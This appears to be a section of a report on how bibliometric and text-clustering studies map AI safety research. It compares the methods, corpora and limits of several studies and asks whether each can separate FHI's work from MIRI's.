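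The method compares wording and ignores reference lists. A language model called SPECTER converts each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the opening paragraphs instead. They then grouped the documents with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the documents, assigns each document to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its documents. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

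K-means produces as many groups as the user requests. Kirchner and colleagues chose five after comparing how well different numbers of groups fitted the data, and acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective. They labelled the groups after looking at the most prolific authors, then checked the labels against the most common words. They listed no affiliations, so the last column of this table adds the institutes for comparison.

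| Cluster | Documents | Most prolific authors, with number of documents | From FHI or MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Levine 55, Abbeel 34, Dragan 29, Russell 23, Armstrong 22 | Armstrong (FHI) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Armstrong 154, Garrabrant 95, Demski 94, Wentworth 57, "Diffractor" 44 | Armstrong (FHI); Garrabrant and Demski (MIRI) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Steinhardt 20, Hendrycks 17, Hubinger 14, Christiano 13, Kohli 11 | Hubinger (MIRI) |
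| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo 21, Dafoe 19, Worley 11, Clark 10, Armstrong 9 | Dafoe and Armstrong (FHI) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong 54, Byrnes 32, Christiano 29, Ngo 25, Shah 25 | Armstrong (FHI) |

The column gives each person's main post at either institute during the period. Armstrong was also a MIRI research associate, and Christiano was an FHI research associate in 2021. "Diffractor" is a pseudonym. The five groups have 3,201 documents in total, 356 more than came from the forum and the preprint server. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

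Agent alignment covers systems that act in an environment, such as robots that learn from rewards. Tool alignment covers systems that turn an input into an output, and in 2022 the standard example was a large language model. Value alignment covers ways of working out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it. The foundations cluster contains the theoretical work that MIRI specialised in, and Kirchner and colleagues describe such work as the historical origin of the field.

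FHI and MIRI overlap in the foundations cluster. Its most prolific author was from Oxford and the next two were from MIRI, which suggests that an Oxford researcher and MIRI's theorists were writing about much the same things. But the overlap again depends on Armstrong, who wrote 154 of the 988 documents, or 16 per cent. Without him, the list of leading authors in foundations would include nobody from FHI. The governance list would still include Dafoe, who ran FHI's programme on the governance of AI, and nobody from MIRI's staff. The two institutes would then appear to specialise in different subjects.

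Location explains the clusters less well. The four leading authors on agent alignment all worked at the University of California, Berkeley, in the same city as MIRI, but their papers are in a different cluster from most of Garrabrant and Demski's work. Armstrong, who wrote in Oxford, is the leading author in the cluster where those two are most prominent. This agrees with the history of the shutdown problem, where MIRI's approach had more in common with Armstrong's than with Russell's.

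These author lists are a rough guide to each institute. A short forum post counts as much as a long paper, and the lists omit everyone who wrote less often. A post that lists one author can also be joint work, since the forum did not let all users list several authors until 2019.

Style may have affected the clusters too. Forum posts and preprints tended to occupy different parts of the map, and most theoretical work appeared on the forum while most applied work appeared as preprints. Two researchers with similar ideas could therefore end up further apart because one wrote posts and the other wrote papers. Critics usually need the same vocabulary as the author they criticize, so a map of wording might place the two sides of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky close together. Kirchner and colleagues caution that similar text does not imply a shared method or research agenda.

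They also found that a gap in their corpus had created a false trend. The number of preprints seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite. The program was only moderately accurate, and would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four when given one of each kind. They used it to add 4,621 papers from the preprint server's AI section, and in the enlarged corpus preprints grew about as quickly as forum posts. The five clusters stayed in place, which suggests that they did not depend on the missing papers.

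The map is now mainly of historical interest. It covers the period when FHI was still open and MIRI's researchers were posting regularly, but it predates most of today's safety papers.

### Clusters from citation links

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research across all of science. Their employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had grouped the world's research publications into clusters by their citation links. They chose keywords for three areas of safety research and found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of the papers used the keywords and at least half the papers were about AI. They kept 13 after reading titles, then checked a random sample of papers from each and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40 per cent appeared relevant.

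Those eight clusters contain 15,197 papers. Three are about robustness, or keeping systems reliable when conditions change or someone attacks them. Two are about interpretability. The other three are about reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from human behaviour or feedback. Reward learning is close to the value learning that Dewey described at MIRI and Bostrom adapted in *Superintelligence*, but these three clusters are mostly research on robots that learn from people.

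The keywords for reward learning included "corrigibility", "value learning" and "wireheading" (an agent's tampering with its own reward signal), but none of these subjects formed its own cluster. A few dozen papers about corrigibility could easily be grouped into a cluster of two thousand about robots, or fall below the 5 per cent threshold in a cluster about something else. The subjects' absence from the eight clusters is therefore better evidence of the size of this literature than of its connections.

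Toner and Acharya describe an extra cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, which fell outside their three technical areas. They judged about 41 per cent of its papers relevant to safety. Its four most-cited works are Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Moravec's *Mind Children*. If MIRI's essays on AI risk are in the database, they are most likely in this cluster. The cluster is broad enough to include Kurzweil and Moravec, who influenced both institutes but belonged to neither.

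Toner and Acharya count even this cluster's papers by country or region, so their figures can't be used to separate Oxford from Berkeley. They combine the United Kingdom with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Oxford's papers are a small part of that total, as MIRI's would be of the total for the United States.

The clusters also change as new papers add citations. The Georgetown map had a major update before Toner and Acharya published, and their clusters no longer existed in their original form, so they list the closest matches in the new version. A finding about FHI and MIRI would need to hold across such updates before one could treat it as a feature of the literature.

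### Both institutes in one corpus

A later corpus deliberately includes both FHI and MIRI. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety with AI ethics using 3,555 papers retrieved by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers come from two conferences. They found no equivalent conferences for safety, so they extended an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers to 1,780 with work from 35 laboratories and other sources. These sources include FHI and two other Oxford centres, the Global Priorities Institute and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as well as MIRI and several other Bay Area organisations, including CHAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

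This corpus avoids two problems with the earlier ones, because it doesn't require a paper to use Bostrom's terms and it includes preprints from the organisations' websites. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added the preprints because safety researchers often bypass peer review. But they compare safety papers with ethics papers, which puts FHI and MIRI in the same group. They found, for example, that mesa-optimisation was almost exclusively a topic of safety papers. The term comes from the paper on learned optimisation that MIRI supported, but the finding doesn't show whether Oxford researchers adopted it.

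They also measured how seriously papers in each field engaged with the other. A language model scored each paper on two scales from 1 to 4, one for engagement with the other field's positions and one for combining the two fields' concerns. They classed a paper as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both scales, and 95.4 per cent of the papers did.

The results show that papers often refer to the other field without engaging with it. About 40 per cent of the safety papers referred to ethics research in some way, but roughly 85 per cent of those were disengaged. Among ethics papers, 25 per cent referred to safety research, and about 84 per cent of those were disengaged. A citation map would count many of these passing mentions as links between the fields.

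Similar scores would help map the links between FHI and MIRI. Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition over several sections of *Superintelligence*. A score for engagement would distinguish this from a single mention in a list of further reading, and both from a critique that rejects the idea.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample of papers themselves to compare with the model's scores. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not independent evidence that the model was right.

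### Withheld and web-only work

Maps built from references and text can't include private papers, and Juric and co-authors wrote in their 2020 survey of AI safety research that MIRI withheld most of its work. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the withheld papers relied on FHI's ideas, so recent maps can't establish how close the institutes were after MIRI stopped publishing by default.

Missing papers could distort a map in either direction. If MIRI publishes less, fewer papers can cite FHI, and the two institutes may look further apart. But a small group of papers is also less likely to form its own cluster. A program may instead merge it with a larger group that includes FHI's papers, which makes the institutes look closer.

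A catalogue may have no record of work that appears only on the web, in which case the work is missing from the map. It may also be missing from other documents' reference lists, which removes any similarity between those documents that came from citing it.

If a catalogue had no record of any work by MIRI authors, the coupling between *Superintelligence* and MIRI's 2014 research agenda would fall from about 0.06 to about 0.05. The catalogue would be missing about 21 of the book's 470 references and 20 of the agenda's 56, including four of the ten they share, so the coupling would be 6/√(449 × 36). The share of the agenda's sources that also appear in the book would fall only slightly, from 18 to 17 per cent.

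In this case, losing MIRI's work from the reference lists would have a modest effect. The calculation exaggerates the loss, because some of the missing works appeared in books and journals that a catalogue would probably include. Losing the agenda would be far worse, because the map would then have no link between the two documents.

A catalogue of journal articles also misses FHI's web-only work, such as technical reports and staff posts, but it still covers FHI better than MIRI. A map based on forum posts will usually cover MIRI better.

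| Map | Corpus | Unit | Method | Can it separate FHI from MIRI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | 3,437 documents that use either of two phrases, of which 1,105 remain | Document | Shared references | No. The catalogue does not identify FHI within Oxford, and the search misses much technical work. |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Forum posts and preprints, mostly up to March 2022 | Post or paper | Similar wording in titles and abstracts | Partly, by looking up where the authors worked. |
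| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 papers in eight clusters, and 1,268 in an extra one | Cluster of papers | Citation links, keywords and manual checks | No. The counts are by country or region. |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 papers, of which 1,780 are on safety | Paper | Wording, topics and scores for engagement | Not in the comparison of safety with ethics, but someone could relabel the papers by institute. |
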